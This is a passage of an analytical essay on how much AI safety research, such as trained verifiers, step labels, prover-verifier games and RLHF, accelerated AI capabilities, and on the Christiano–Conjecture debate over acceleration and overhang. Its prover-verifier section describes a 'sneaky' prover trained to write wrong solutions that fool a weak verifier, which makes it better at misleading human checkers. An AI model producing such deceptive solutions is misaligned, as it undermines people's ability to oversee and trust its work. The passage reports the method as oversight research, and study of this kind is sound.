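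A correlation also doesn't show why anyone did the work. A company might reduce reasoning errors only to sell more subscriptions, and an alignment team might raise general capability while trying to make a model honest. The correlation doesn't show that a measure has no value for safety, either. Even if stronger models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may be dangerous, particularly if they are harder to spot.

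If a safety measure improves whenever models become more capable, it would probably have improved without dedicated safety research, so safety researchers can claim less credit for the improvement. We can't infer from this correlation whether their work made models more capable sooner.

### From verifiers to o1

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a list of contributors. Many of those names also appear on the verifier papers. The table includes a paper on prover-verifier games, which is described in the next part.

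| Paper | Authors | On the o1 list | Listed under reasoning research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Uesato and colleagues | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Lightman and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Prover-verifier games | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the seven people listed as leading the o1 research, Jerry Tworek, Łukasz Kaiser and Mark Chen, had worked on Cobbe's verifier. Eight of the 21 foundational contributors OpenAI names appear in the paper by Lightman and colleagues, four as authors and four in the acknowledgements. One of the eight, Francis Song, had worked on DeepMind's step labels before moving to OpenAI. Uesato also came from DeepMind, but OpenAI lists him under evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

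This overlap is good evidence that OpenAI kept the same people working on reasoning from 2021 to 2024, but weak evidence that o1 used their verifiers. Researchers who were good at getting language models to do mathematics would probably have joined the o1 project even if they had never trained a verifier. They may have brought useful experience, but we can't tell how much from a list of names.

The step-label paper had mixed aims, and it looks like a joint project by people who mostly went on to work on either reasoning or oversight. Five of its ten authors (Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman, Baker and Sutskever) are on the o1 list. Three others, Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, are not on that list but co-wrote the paper on prover-verifier games. (The Reimar Leike on the o1 list is a different person.) Leaving OpenAI doesn't by itself explain Leike's absence, because Sutskever also left in May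 2024 and is listed. The two groups did overlap, since Baker also helped test o1 for safety problems and two of the researchers on prover-verifier games worked on o1's reasoning.

### Work that began as oversight

If oversight research led to better reasoning models, the clearest examples should come from projects with little purpose besides oversight. OpenAI's work on critique models is one candidate. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and these critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Nat McAleese and colleagues later did something similar for code.

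Some of this work may have fed into the step-label project. Before training their large verifiers, Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They describe a third of it only as "critiques grading data" and don't say where that third came from. Their smaller models were trained without the critique data and still showed the advantage of step labels, so that result did not depend on it.

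Prover-verifier games are a clearer case of oversight research. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea from Cem Anil and colleagues to get powerful models to write solutions that people could check. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and a stronger model, the prover, to play two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier.

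For the kennel problem, a helpful prover might write that the shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs 6, which makes 21 a day and 147 a week. A sneaky prover might write that the shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 and the bulldogs eat 3, which makes 18 a day and 126 a week. This counts only one bulldog, which a quick reader could miss. The verifier is then trained on such solutions, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler mistakes in the next round.

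Kirchner and colleagues found that, as training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produced a model that was better at misleading people. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors assessing solutions from a model trained only to be correct as they did with the new method.

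The design fits an oversight aim much better than a reasoning aim. A team that wanted the most correct answers would have used the strongest verifier available. Kirchner and colleagues used a weak one to represent people checking a system more capable than themselves, and they accepted a compromise between accuracy and clarity. This was oversight research, but it could still have helped capabilities, because a verifier trained on many wrong solutions written to fool it is harder to exploit. Such exploitation was one reason DeepSeek gave up on step-level judges in training.

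In the summer of 2025, press reports citing unnamed sources described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI and connected it with GPT-5. It was apparently a language model that checked another model's answers, looking things up where necessary, so that OpenAI could use reinforcement learning on tasks without an answer key. If OpenAI developed it from critique models or prover-verifier games, it would be a major capability spillover from oversight research.

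OpenAI's researchers have confirmed only part of this on the record. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu discussed the experimental model that had reached a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Hsu said that their methods included grading "outputs that aren't single answers", and that others at OpenAI were applying them beyond mathematics. But she said of this work, "It's not in GPT‑5." Her statement rules out the simplest version of the story, in which the same method was behind both the Olympiad result and GPT-5. The press reports could still be right, because OpenAI could have used a different learned judge for GPT-5.

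Neither researcher explained how the grading worked or mentioned the earlier oversight projects. Wei said he was on MathGen, which suggests a link to the reasoning team at least as much as to the oversight team. McAleese and Yining Chen both worked on prover-verifier games and then on o1, so they could have carried ideas from one to the other, but no public source documents that they did.

The resemblance between the methods doesn't establish a connection. Many groups have thought of asking one language model to grade another, and Anthropic was already training models on AI feedback in 2022. Even if the press reports are right, OpenAI's reasoning researchers could have developed a universal verifier from that idea without using prover-verifier games. An estimate of the speed-up from oversight research can include spillover from prover-verifier games as a possibility, but should not treat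 it as established.

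## A range in months for trained verifiers

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many days or months research on trained verifiers brought AI forward. The nearest published figure is in training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates how much more compute it would take to train an ordinary model to perform as well as an improved one. For Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, it would take more than 26 times as much, and step labels added about another factor of 8.

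Converting the 26-fold gain into months gives a wide range, because estimates of the yearly rate of progress differ. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because their algorithms and training data improve. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the reduction at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 26-fold gain equals log 26 / log 10 = 1.4 years of progress, or 17 months. The post's 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the gain could equal anything from ten months to nearly five years. Other estimates disagree just as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three in which the required compute halves every six to eight months, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has it halving every two.

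Even an exact conversion would not give a speed-up. The 26-fold gain is measured against a single answer rather than a vote, and it takes about 200 times the computation per question. Because the gain is one-off, it also can't bring a capability forward by more than the lead time.

A better starting point is the measured pace of AI progress as a whole. The calculation below is original to this report, and two of its inputs are little better than guesses.

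### An upper bound from the 2024 acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fits two connected straight lines to the 17 scores that set a record. In the best fit, the lines meet at 8 April 2024, and the slope rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

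Reasoning models, which use far more test-time compute than earlier ones, were arriving during that year. To get an upper bound, suppose that test-time compute caused all of the acceleration. Without it, the field would have continued at the old rate, and each month would have produced only 1/1.9 as much progress as a month at the new rate. Each month of delay would therefore have cost

1 − 1/1.9 = 0.47 months

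of progress at the new rate. (This is the earlier formula for a rate effect, with r at 90%.) Lead times of 3, 9 and 18 months, which cover the estimates for step labels, give speed-ups of 1.4, 4.3 and 8.5 months.

Only some of this is a spillover from safety research. Trained verifiers account for part of what test-time compute achieved, and safety aims motivated part of the work on verifiers. Multiplying by both shares gives the estimates in the last column.

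| Lead time | Upper bound | Verifiers' share of the gain | Share of verifier work due to safety aims | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 months | 2% | 20% | 4 hours |
| 9 months | 4.3 months | 10% | 50% | 0.2 months |
| 18 months | 8.5 months | 30% | 80% | 2 months |

In the middle row, a 9-month delay sets progress back by 9 × 0.47 = 4.3 months. A tenth of that is 0.43 months, and half of that tenth is about 0.2 months, or six days.

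The 10% is low because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a learned judge, so a reasoning model doesn't need one. It is above zero because OpenAI has never explained how it rewarded o1 during training. The 50% is a compromise between Cobbe's verifier, which was probably a reasoning project, and DeepMind's step labels, which were mostly oversight research. The 50% also corrects the longest lead time, which depends on the assumption that nobody with a safety motive would have worked on step labels for any other reason.

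### What else changed in 2024

The timing is an imperfect fit for reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release.

The method probably explains much of this mismatch. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September would pull the estimated break earlier. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data to 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day of o1-preview's release, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross in about February 2024, so a single bent line could easily bend in April even if nothing changed until September.

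A better-timed break in the trend still wouldn't show that test-time compute was responsible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) points out that within a few months, developers were spending more compute on answering questions, doing more reinforcement learning and training models to write out their reasoning. A trend line cannot separate the effects of changes that happened so close together.

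Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on several mathematics and science tests as they would have from about ten times more pre-training compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so comparing its scores in both modes with its predecessor's gives some idea of where the gain came from. About half came from the new training and half from thinking for longer. If only the second half counts as test-time compute, the upper bound also falls by half. That may be too strict, since the training teaches a model to use the extra time well. The comparison also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its predecessor with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

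The kind of task matters too. The 2026 report tested four measures of capability and found an acceleration in three, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. There was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, however, so a change would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI suggests that the gains may be concentrated where a program can check the answer. But developers could most easily do without trained verifiers on those tasks. The index may therefore be measuring an acceleration to which verifiers contributed very little, and may hardly register any help they gave with proofs or other work that has no answer key.

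### A jump or a faster rate

In the upper bound, the acceleration is a lasting change of rate rather than a one-off jump. The 2026 report found that reasoning models jumped ahead of the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast.

In the data to September 2026, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models gained 6. The initial 4.7-point jump equaled about nine months of progress at the slower rate, but it doesn't affect the upper bound, because rivals would have had the same jump later. Only the difference between the two rates has a lasting effect. With these newer figures, each month of delay sets progress back by 1 − 6/14 = 0.57 months instead of 0.47, so a 9-month delay sets it back by about five months.

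But the faster rate may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about a different measure of progress, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. Developers started by spending very little on it, so they could increase that spending many times over at modest cost, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part of the budget. A company that discovered reasoning models 9 months late would have started with more computers, so it could have gone through the same phase faster. The acceleration would then be a long one-off gain, and the effect of the delay would eventually disappear. The index's best scores were still rising in a straight line in mid-2026, so it does not yet show a slowdown.

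Even if reasoning models permanently changed the rate of progress, trained verifiers could have given only a one-off gain. The comparisons with majority voting suggest this, because the verifiers' margin over voting shrank as models improved. If the gain was one-off, verifier research had almost no effect on when today's systems arrived. If we assume only a one-in-four chance that verifiers changed the rate, the expected speed-up falls from six days to less than two.

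A further problem affects any measurement of months on this index. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, because assumptions in the statistical model determine the size of the intervals. A rise from 130 to 140 may therefore not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. If we stretched the lower part of the scale, the old rate would look faster and the acceleration smaller.

Comparing release dates avoids this, because it depends only on which model scored higher. OpenAI's o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview, scored 136.6. The first non-reasoning model to beat it was GPT-4.5, which came out 168 days later. So the whole reasoning approach brought that level of capability forward by about five and a half months. This estimate may be too high, because without reasoning models OpenAI might have put more effort into GPT-4.5 and released it sooner.

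### Credit for one method among many

Research on the sources of algorithmic progress gives several reasons to distrust the share assigned to any single method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but combining the improvements produced only a 7.9-fold reduction.

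The improvements overlapped, so they saved less together than the sum of their separate savings. On a logarithmic scale, where savings that multiply can be added, the separate savings exceed the real total by about half. Verifiers overlap with voting and longer reasoning in the same way, because all three correct some of the same mistakes. If the overlap were equally large, a verifier that appeared to account for 15% of the gain when tested alone would account for about 10%.

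The choice of baseline matters as well. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and not at all compared with ordinary transformers. The measured gain from verifiers also depends on the baseline, as the comparisons with voting showed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* attributes a gain of more than 2,000 times on two mathematics benchmarks to careful data cleaning and majority voting, without any verifier. Although this is 80 times the figure for verifiers, the two aren't comparable, because they come from different models and tests, and data cleaning alone accounts for a gain of at least 67 times. Still, the result shows that a large multiple is weak evidence that developers needed a particular method.

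Some methods deserve a large share. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the savings they reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both saved more compute in bigger models. If trained verifiers were a change of this kind, 10% could be far too low, and tests on the small models of 2021 might not have revealed this.

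This evidence is indirect, however. The study excludes reasoning models and reinforcement learning and, as Epoch AI notes, extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also argues that most of the improvement may have come from better data instead of better algorithms. That could raise the verifiers' share, because developers can use a trained verifier to select a model's best solutions and train later models on them. But they can also select solutions with an answer key, so better data isn't necessarily due to verifiers.

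### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks the four numerical inputs by how much they change the answer. The range for the effect of a delay comes from Epoch AI's 90% interval for the acceleration, in which the new rate is 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. The other ranges are judgements.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers' share of the gain | 2% | 10% | 30% | 15 |
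| Lead time | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months | 6 |
| Share due to safety aims | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| Cost of each month of delay | 0.23 months | 0.47 months | 0.68 months | 3 |

The verifiers' share matters most and has the least direct evidence. A full description of how OpenAI trained o1 would narrow the range more than a better measurement of the acceleration. The table omits whether verifiers changed the rate of progress because that is closer to a yes-or-no question. If they did not, the lasting speed-up is about zero regardless of the other inputs.

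The extremes of four hours and two months are both unlikely, because each requires three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. If the four inputs are independent, combining their uncertainties as the root of the sum of squares on a log scale gives a range from under a day to about four weeks, around the middle estimate of six days. The inputs are probably not quite independent. If verifiers had been essential to reasoning models, more companies would have had a reason to look for them, so a large share would tend to come with a short lead. This makes the top of the range even less likely.

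The calculation leaves out any extra investment that followed. If each month of speed-up attracted investment that added another half a month, the six days would become twelve, which is still well inside the range.

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, or roughly every four. At that four-month rate, if safety researchers' work on verifiers sped up AI by six days, a model that can now handle a one-hour task would have handled one of about 58 minutes without that work. If the speed-up was four weeks, the figure would be about 51 minutes.

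The full upper bound of 8.5 months would matter much more, because it is more than two doublings and would cut the hour to about 14 minutes. Forecasters did not react as if reasoning models had brought AI forward by that much. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* remarks that forecasts of when AGI will arrive had changed little after o1 appeared. This is only a rough check, since some forecasters may have already expected something like o1, and others may have been slow to notice how much progress had sped up.

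## Whether a small speed-up excuses the work

Whether the researchers were right to do the work depends on how much it improved safety as well as how much it sped up AI. A large enough gain in safety might justify a speed-up of several months, but research that achieved nothing wouldn't justify even six days. Christiano claimed that RLHF sped up AI only slightly and that it helped with alignment. His critics think the first claim excuses the work much less than he suggests.

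### If others would have done it anyway

In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. By the commenter's reasoning, he said, people who scale up language models have no effect on AGI either, since somebody else would have done it. He added that any harm from RLHF would still have to be weighed against its benefits.

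The commenter was right that nobody can use replaceability to excuse the harm and then keep the whole benefit. Suppose that having RLHF does b units of good and h units of harm each month, and that OpenAI had it L months before anyone else would have. The net effect is

L(b − h).

A shorter lead makes the result smaller but can't change its sign. If b is 2 and h is 3, an eight-month lead causes 8 units of net harm and a one-month lead causes 1.

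However, developing a method early often brings its safety benefits forward by more than its harms. Safety researchers can study a method's failures as soon as it works in one laboratory, while most of the harm from faster AI requires products, customers and investors. OpenAI published RLHF in 2017. If a rival would otherwise have developed it in 2021, safety researchers had it four years early, but a product like ChatGPT could still have come out when ChatGPT did. A rival that wanted a better chatbot might also have trained one with RLHF without ever studying how the method fails, which would make the safety lead longer.

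However, some failures only show up when millions of people use a system, so learning about them early requires deploying it early. A published paper can also help competitors before anyone sells a product.

Christiano wanted RLHF early because he hoped to build on it. Debate and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, both use a reward learned from an expensive judge. But he found the most compelling argument against his work's impact to be that most of this follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and only started working later. He had expected interesting results from a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on methods that suit smaller models while waiting for somebody else to develop RLHF. If that is right, the four years in the example were worth much less to safety than they appear.

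The other half of Christiano's answer, that he did things differently, doesn't depend on the lead in the same way. He thought that without RLHF, people would have relied on cruder fixes that gave them no reward function to adjust. If an early choice of method lasts, its effects last too, even if the lead was short, though those effects may not be good. Several commenters thought a model trained only to predict text is safer than one trained to earn reward, so RLHF had pushed the field in a worse direction. Christiano found their arguments unpersuasive and thought only experiments could settle the matter.

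### A hundred small contributions

Three weeks after Christiano's post, the alignment company Conjecture published a critique, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which calls the claim that others would soon do the same work a dangerous argument. Conjecture argues that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to the rest. It adds that if every alignment researcher took this view, "their marginal accelerations would quickly add up".

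Suppose that 100 researchers each bring AI forward by 3 days, meaning that AI would arrive 3 days later if that researcher alone had done nothing. These effects add up to 300 days, or about ten months, but the researchers' combined effect may differ from that sum, depending on how their contributions are related.

| How the contributions are related | Sum of individual effects | Effect of removing all 100 |
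|---|---|---|
| 100 separate and lasting improvements | 300 days | 300 days |
| 100 people looking for one method, alongside 100 others | 300 days | 597 days |
| Ten projects that each need all ten members | 300 days | 30 days |

Adding up is valid for separate improvements, as long as none of them makes another less useful and rivals don't catch up.

When people are all looking for the same method, adding up their individual effects underestimates their combined effect. In the arrival model used earlier for rival groups, n people need D/n days on average, where D is the time one person would need alone. If D is 119,400 days, 200 people need 597 days. Removing one of them adds only 3 days (119,400/199 − 119,400/200) because the other 199 are still looking. Removing all 100 safety researchers raises the time to 1,194 days, a delay of 597 days, while their individual effects add up to only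 300 days.

For the joint projects, adding up the members' individual speed-ups gives too large a total, as it did for Sempere's two donors. Each member gets credit for a project's full 3 days, but the ten projects together bring AI forward by only 30 days.

Conjecture's objection is strongest when the "others" who would soon have done the work are also alignment researchers using the same excuse. It is much weaker if the others only want more capable AI, since they would carry on whatever alignment researchers decided. For RLHF, the strength of the objection therefore depends on whether Schulman counts as a safety researcher.

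The benefits of the work add up too. If each of the 100 researchers did enough for safety to justify a 3-day speed-up, then their separate improvements add up to a ten-month speed-up and a hundred times as much safety progress, and the balance is still positive. Adding up the speed-ups shows that the harm isn't too small to consider, but it doesn't refute Christiano's other claim that the benefits were larger. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued that the prospect of others doing the work soon only shows that the harm is small, so nobody could reasonably use it to justify research that just makes AI more capable.

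In the same comments, Christiano estimated the effect of all safety researchers at once, which avoids the problem of adding up individuals. He multiplied three numbers:

- A is the number of people working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- B is how much these people accelerate capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
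- C is how bad a month of faster capabilities is, compared with how good a month of faster safety research is. He used 10.

With these figures, a year of work by every safety researcher brings capabilities forward by 0.1% to 1% of a year, or about nine hours to four days. After multiplying by 10, the harm cancels 1% to 10% of the value of the safety research. Christiano's own estimate was nearer 1%, partly because better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also bring AI forward. He thought capabilities research accounted for less than 30% of progress in AI.

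Christiano believed his main disagreement with the safety community was about B. Many people seemed to put it closer to 100%, or 1,000% for good alignment work. At 100%, the harm would cancel between a tenth and all of the benefit, and at 1,000%, it would equal or exceed the benefit. RLHF probably had a much higher B than the average safety project, so Christiano's figure for the whole field is a poor guide to whether people should have developed RLHF. The figure is more useful for deciding how much effort to spend on avoiding side effects in general. Christiano thought that if researchers ruled out 30% of possible safety topics, they would lose at least two to four times as much as if they did 30% less of everything.

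The product also assumes that the safety research works. Christiano pointed out that people who call a project harmful often think it does nothing for safety. If they are right, the project would be a waste of time even if it had no side effects, and he thought they should make that their main argument.

### A week early, now or later

Conjecture also argued that acceleration does more damage if it comes early. Progress often follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential until researchers exhaust the current approach, so a small early gain makes a large difference later. Conjecture's graph shows two such curves, with the higher one reaching "lethal" AGI much sooner.

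Shah replied that on an exponential, compounding adds nothing to the estimate. Let capability C grow at a rate proportional to its size, so that dC/dt = kC and C(t) = C₀e^(kt). A discovery worth s weeks of normal progress changes this to

C(t) = C₀e^(k(t + s)).

The new curve reaches every capability level s weeks sooner than the original. If capability doubles every year, a one-week lead makes AI systems 1.3% more capable on any given day. Ten years later, the absolute gap is about a thousand times larger, but the field also progresses a thousand times faster, so it would still close the gap in a week.

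Conjecture's graph looks alarming because it shows a large increase. Shah estimated that the increase equals what everyone else in the field would achieve in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave an example with money. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment that grows at 20% a year, it would be worth $12.4 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows at 20%, the extra money is 2% of the total at both dates and puts the field 40 days ahead each time.

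An early discovery can still matter more because of rate effects and extra investment, but anyone whose estimate of the speed-up already includes them shouldn't count them again.

A permanent shift moves every later date by the same amount, so the timing dispute is about what people would have done with the lost time. Christiano wrote in a footnote to his post that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm, and plausibly helped, because people were doing so little work to reduce the risk in any week of 2018.

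The date of a speed-up matters to Christiano. Suppose the world would have spent ten years with weak AI systems and then two years with systems strong enough to be dangerous. A discovery during the weak period that moves everything forward by a week shortens the ten years by a week and leaves the two years intact, so researchers who need to study strong systems lose no time with them. Christiano thinks most of the safety community's current work is at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. If so, losing a week in 2018 did at most a tenth as much harm as losing a week close to a catastrophe would.

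People whose work depends on calendar time do lose the week. Governments need time to pass laws, universities need time to train researchers, and mathematicians working on a theory of alignment may not need strong AI systems at all. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, thinks progress on alignment has to happen largely in sequence, so adding people late can't make up for lost years. Christiano disagrees and thinks Soares has given no real evidence for this.

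Even if Soares is right, a one-week speed-up probably wouldn't determine whether alignment research finishes in time. Suppose the necessary research is equally likely to finish at any time from ten years before dangerous AI arrives to ten years after. Bringing AI forward by a week then has about a one in a thousand chance of making the research finish too late. That is still a serious risk when the outcome could be human extinction. But bringing the necessary alignment research forward by a week has the same chance of making it finish in time. The two effects would cancel out if RLHF advanced that research by as much as it advanced AI, though someone who accepts Soares's claim about sequence may well doubt that RLHF advanced it at all.

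### Progress that comes back later

Christiano's other argument is about overhang, the gap between what existing AI systems could do and what people have so far got them to do. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake. Similarly, if researchers slow down spending on bigger models, companies can later increase it faster from a lower starting point. Christiano would rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because at $1 billion a rich company could immediately train something ten times larger. He expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF.

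He gave a numerical example in his reply to Conjecture. Suppose making AI look better by one year now brings the whole timeline forward by only half a year, because building chips, training people and developing products all take time of their own. The world loses one year now and gets half a year back later. If v is how much more valuable a later year is than a present one, and r is the fraction of the lost time that returns, the net effect is

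rv − 1.

The result is zero if half of the time comes back (r = 0.5) and later years are twice as valuable (v = 2). If only a fifth of the time came back, later years would have to be five times as valuable to break even.

Christiano guessed that faster AI progress had switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that by 2023 it was probably harmful. Conjecture put the change at about GPT-2. OpenAI started its RLHF research before either model, but the method's main commercial effect came after both. So even on Christiano's view, the early research could have been good for the world and the later chatbot boom bad. Judging the research therefore depends on how much of the boom one attributes to it.

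Conjecture's main reply is that nobody can clearly distinguish closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this method for a few years before it became widely known, and this delay "drastically slowed down progress". Once the method was public, laboratories trained their models to use it, which made the models more capable and attracted investment. Conjecture also warned that a capability safe in one model may be dangerous in the next, so people who extract everything they can from today's models are taking a risk they can't measure.

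Christiano thought the delay to chain-of-thought prompting had almost no effect. In his view, the method became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and people inside laboratories had discussed it many times independently of AI Dungeon. He considered a lack of simple ideas like this and RLHF an especially bad reason for progress to be slow, because developers can catch up on them so quickly. His view implies that r is high for RLHF and that avoiding RLHF could never have delayed AI for long.

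Shah added that Conjecture's reply isn't really a rebuttal. Christiano agrees that closing an overhang brings more capability sooner, but claims it leaves less to discover suddenly later. Conjecture's better answer is that researchers might never have made the later discovery, or might have discovered something else. It thinks the field settled on scaling up large, general language models partly by accident, after GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to them. Without that attention, researchers might have continued with smaller, specialised systems. Delay would then have changed which path they took, rather than leaving the same progress to be discovered later.

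Another commenter thought that closing an overhang early is clearly good only if it would almost certainly close anyway and closing it doesn't lead people to spend more or find further improvements. RLHF arguably meets the first condition, but the money that followed ChatGPT makes the second very doubtful. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggested that people could instead notice the overhang and collectively decide not to rush. That would remove the problem, but it requires much more cooperation than persuading one team not to publish.

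AI Impacts, which studies the history of technological progress, looked at whether large advances in AI and other technologies slow later progress. One of its researchers commented on Conjecture's post that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards. This counts against Christiano's argument, since it suggests that a field which jumps ahead stays ahead. But the researcher called the work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, and most of the trends were roughly exponential throughout.

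The best evidence about r would come from techniques that arrived late by accident, such as when a paper was lost or a team broke up. If the field returned to its old trend within a year or so of finding such a technique, it made up most of the lost time, as Christiano expects. If it stayed behind by the full delay, Conjecture is right that holding back gains time. Evidence about v would come from comparing safety research done on weak and strong systems and counting how many of the earlier results are still useful. Judging whether the catch-up was dangerously abrupt would also require measuring how fast capabilities and spending rose during it and whether safety measures kept pace.

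### Joining the companies that build AI

Christiano thought the side effects of safety research mattered much less than deliberately advancing AI in order to make it safer. In his 2023 comments, he judged OpenAI to be probably bad for existential safety overall. He thought Anthropic also accelerated AI, but less, and that its expected impact was good. Still, he felt uneasy about such plans and would not pursue one himself. Conjecture asked why he wouldn't pursue one if he expected a good result, and argued that a plan that accelerates AI should count as bad until somebody shows otherwise.

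*What just happened?*, a later post, makes a much broader accusation. It argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. It also argues that a "pragmatic" approach to alignment helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety. This could be true even if RLHF itself brought AI forward by only a few days, because the accusation covers founding companies, recruiting for them and giving them a good reputation, which an estimate for one method leaves out.

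Some safety researchers have nevertheless continued to join AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a grant-maker after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety, but he still supported restraint in developing capabilities.

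The symmetry argument applies to jobs as well as discoveries. If Anthropic would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the new employee's effect is the difference between the two people. Someone who works on a model's character might differ from their replacement mainly in how much they care about safety, in which case hiring them would speed up AI very little. The main difference might instead be faster progress if the new employee is an unusually talented engineer who trains bigger models. But if every safety-minded candidate turned down these jobs, the company might struggle to find good replacements, so their combined effect on its progress could be much larger than any one person's.

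People who support joining these companies say that if safety researchers can make real progress on alignment there, the benefit far outweighs any speed-up. Many critics reject that premise because they think the companies are not seriously trying to solve alignment and will sideline employees whose conclusions threaten profits. Estimating the speed-up cannot settle this disagreement, which is about whether the research will have any benefit.

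A commenter in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, proposed comparing the chance that additional alignment research saves humanity from extinction with the chance that it makes AI more capable and so causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The commenter considered the second very unlikely, because a world that close to disaster would probably be doomed anyway.

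The commenter compares the right two quantities, but the reason for dismissing the second also applies to the first. If a little more alignment research is enough to save everyone, the world was already close to safety and might well have been saved without that research. To favour the research, the commenter would need to show that it advances alignment more than it advances AI.
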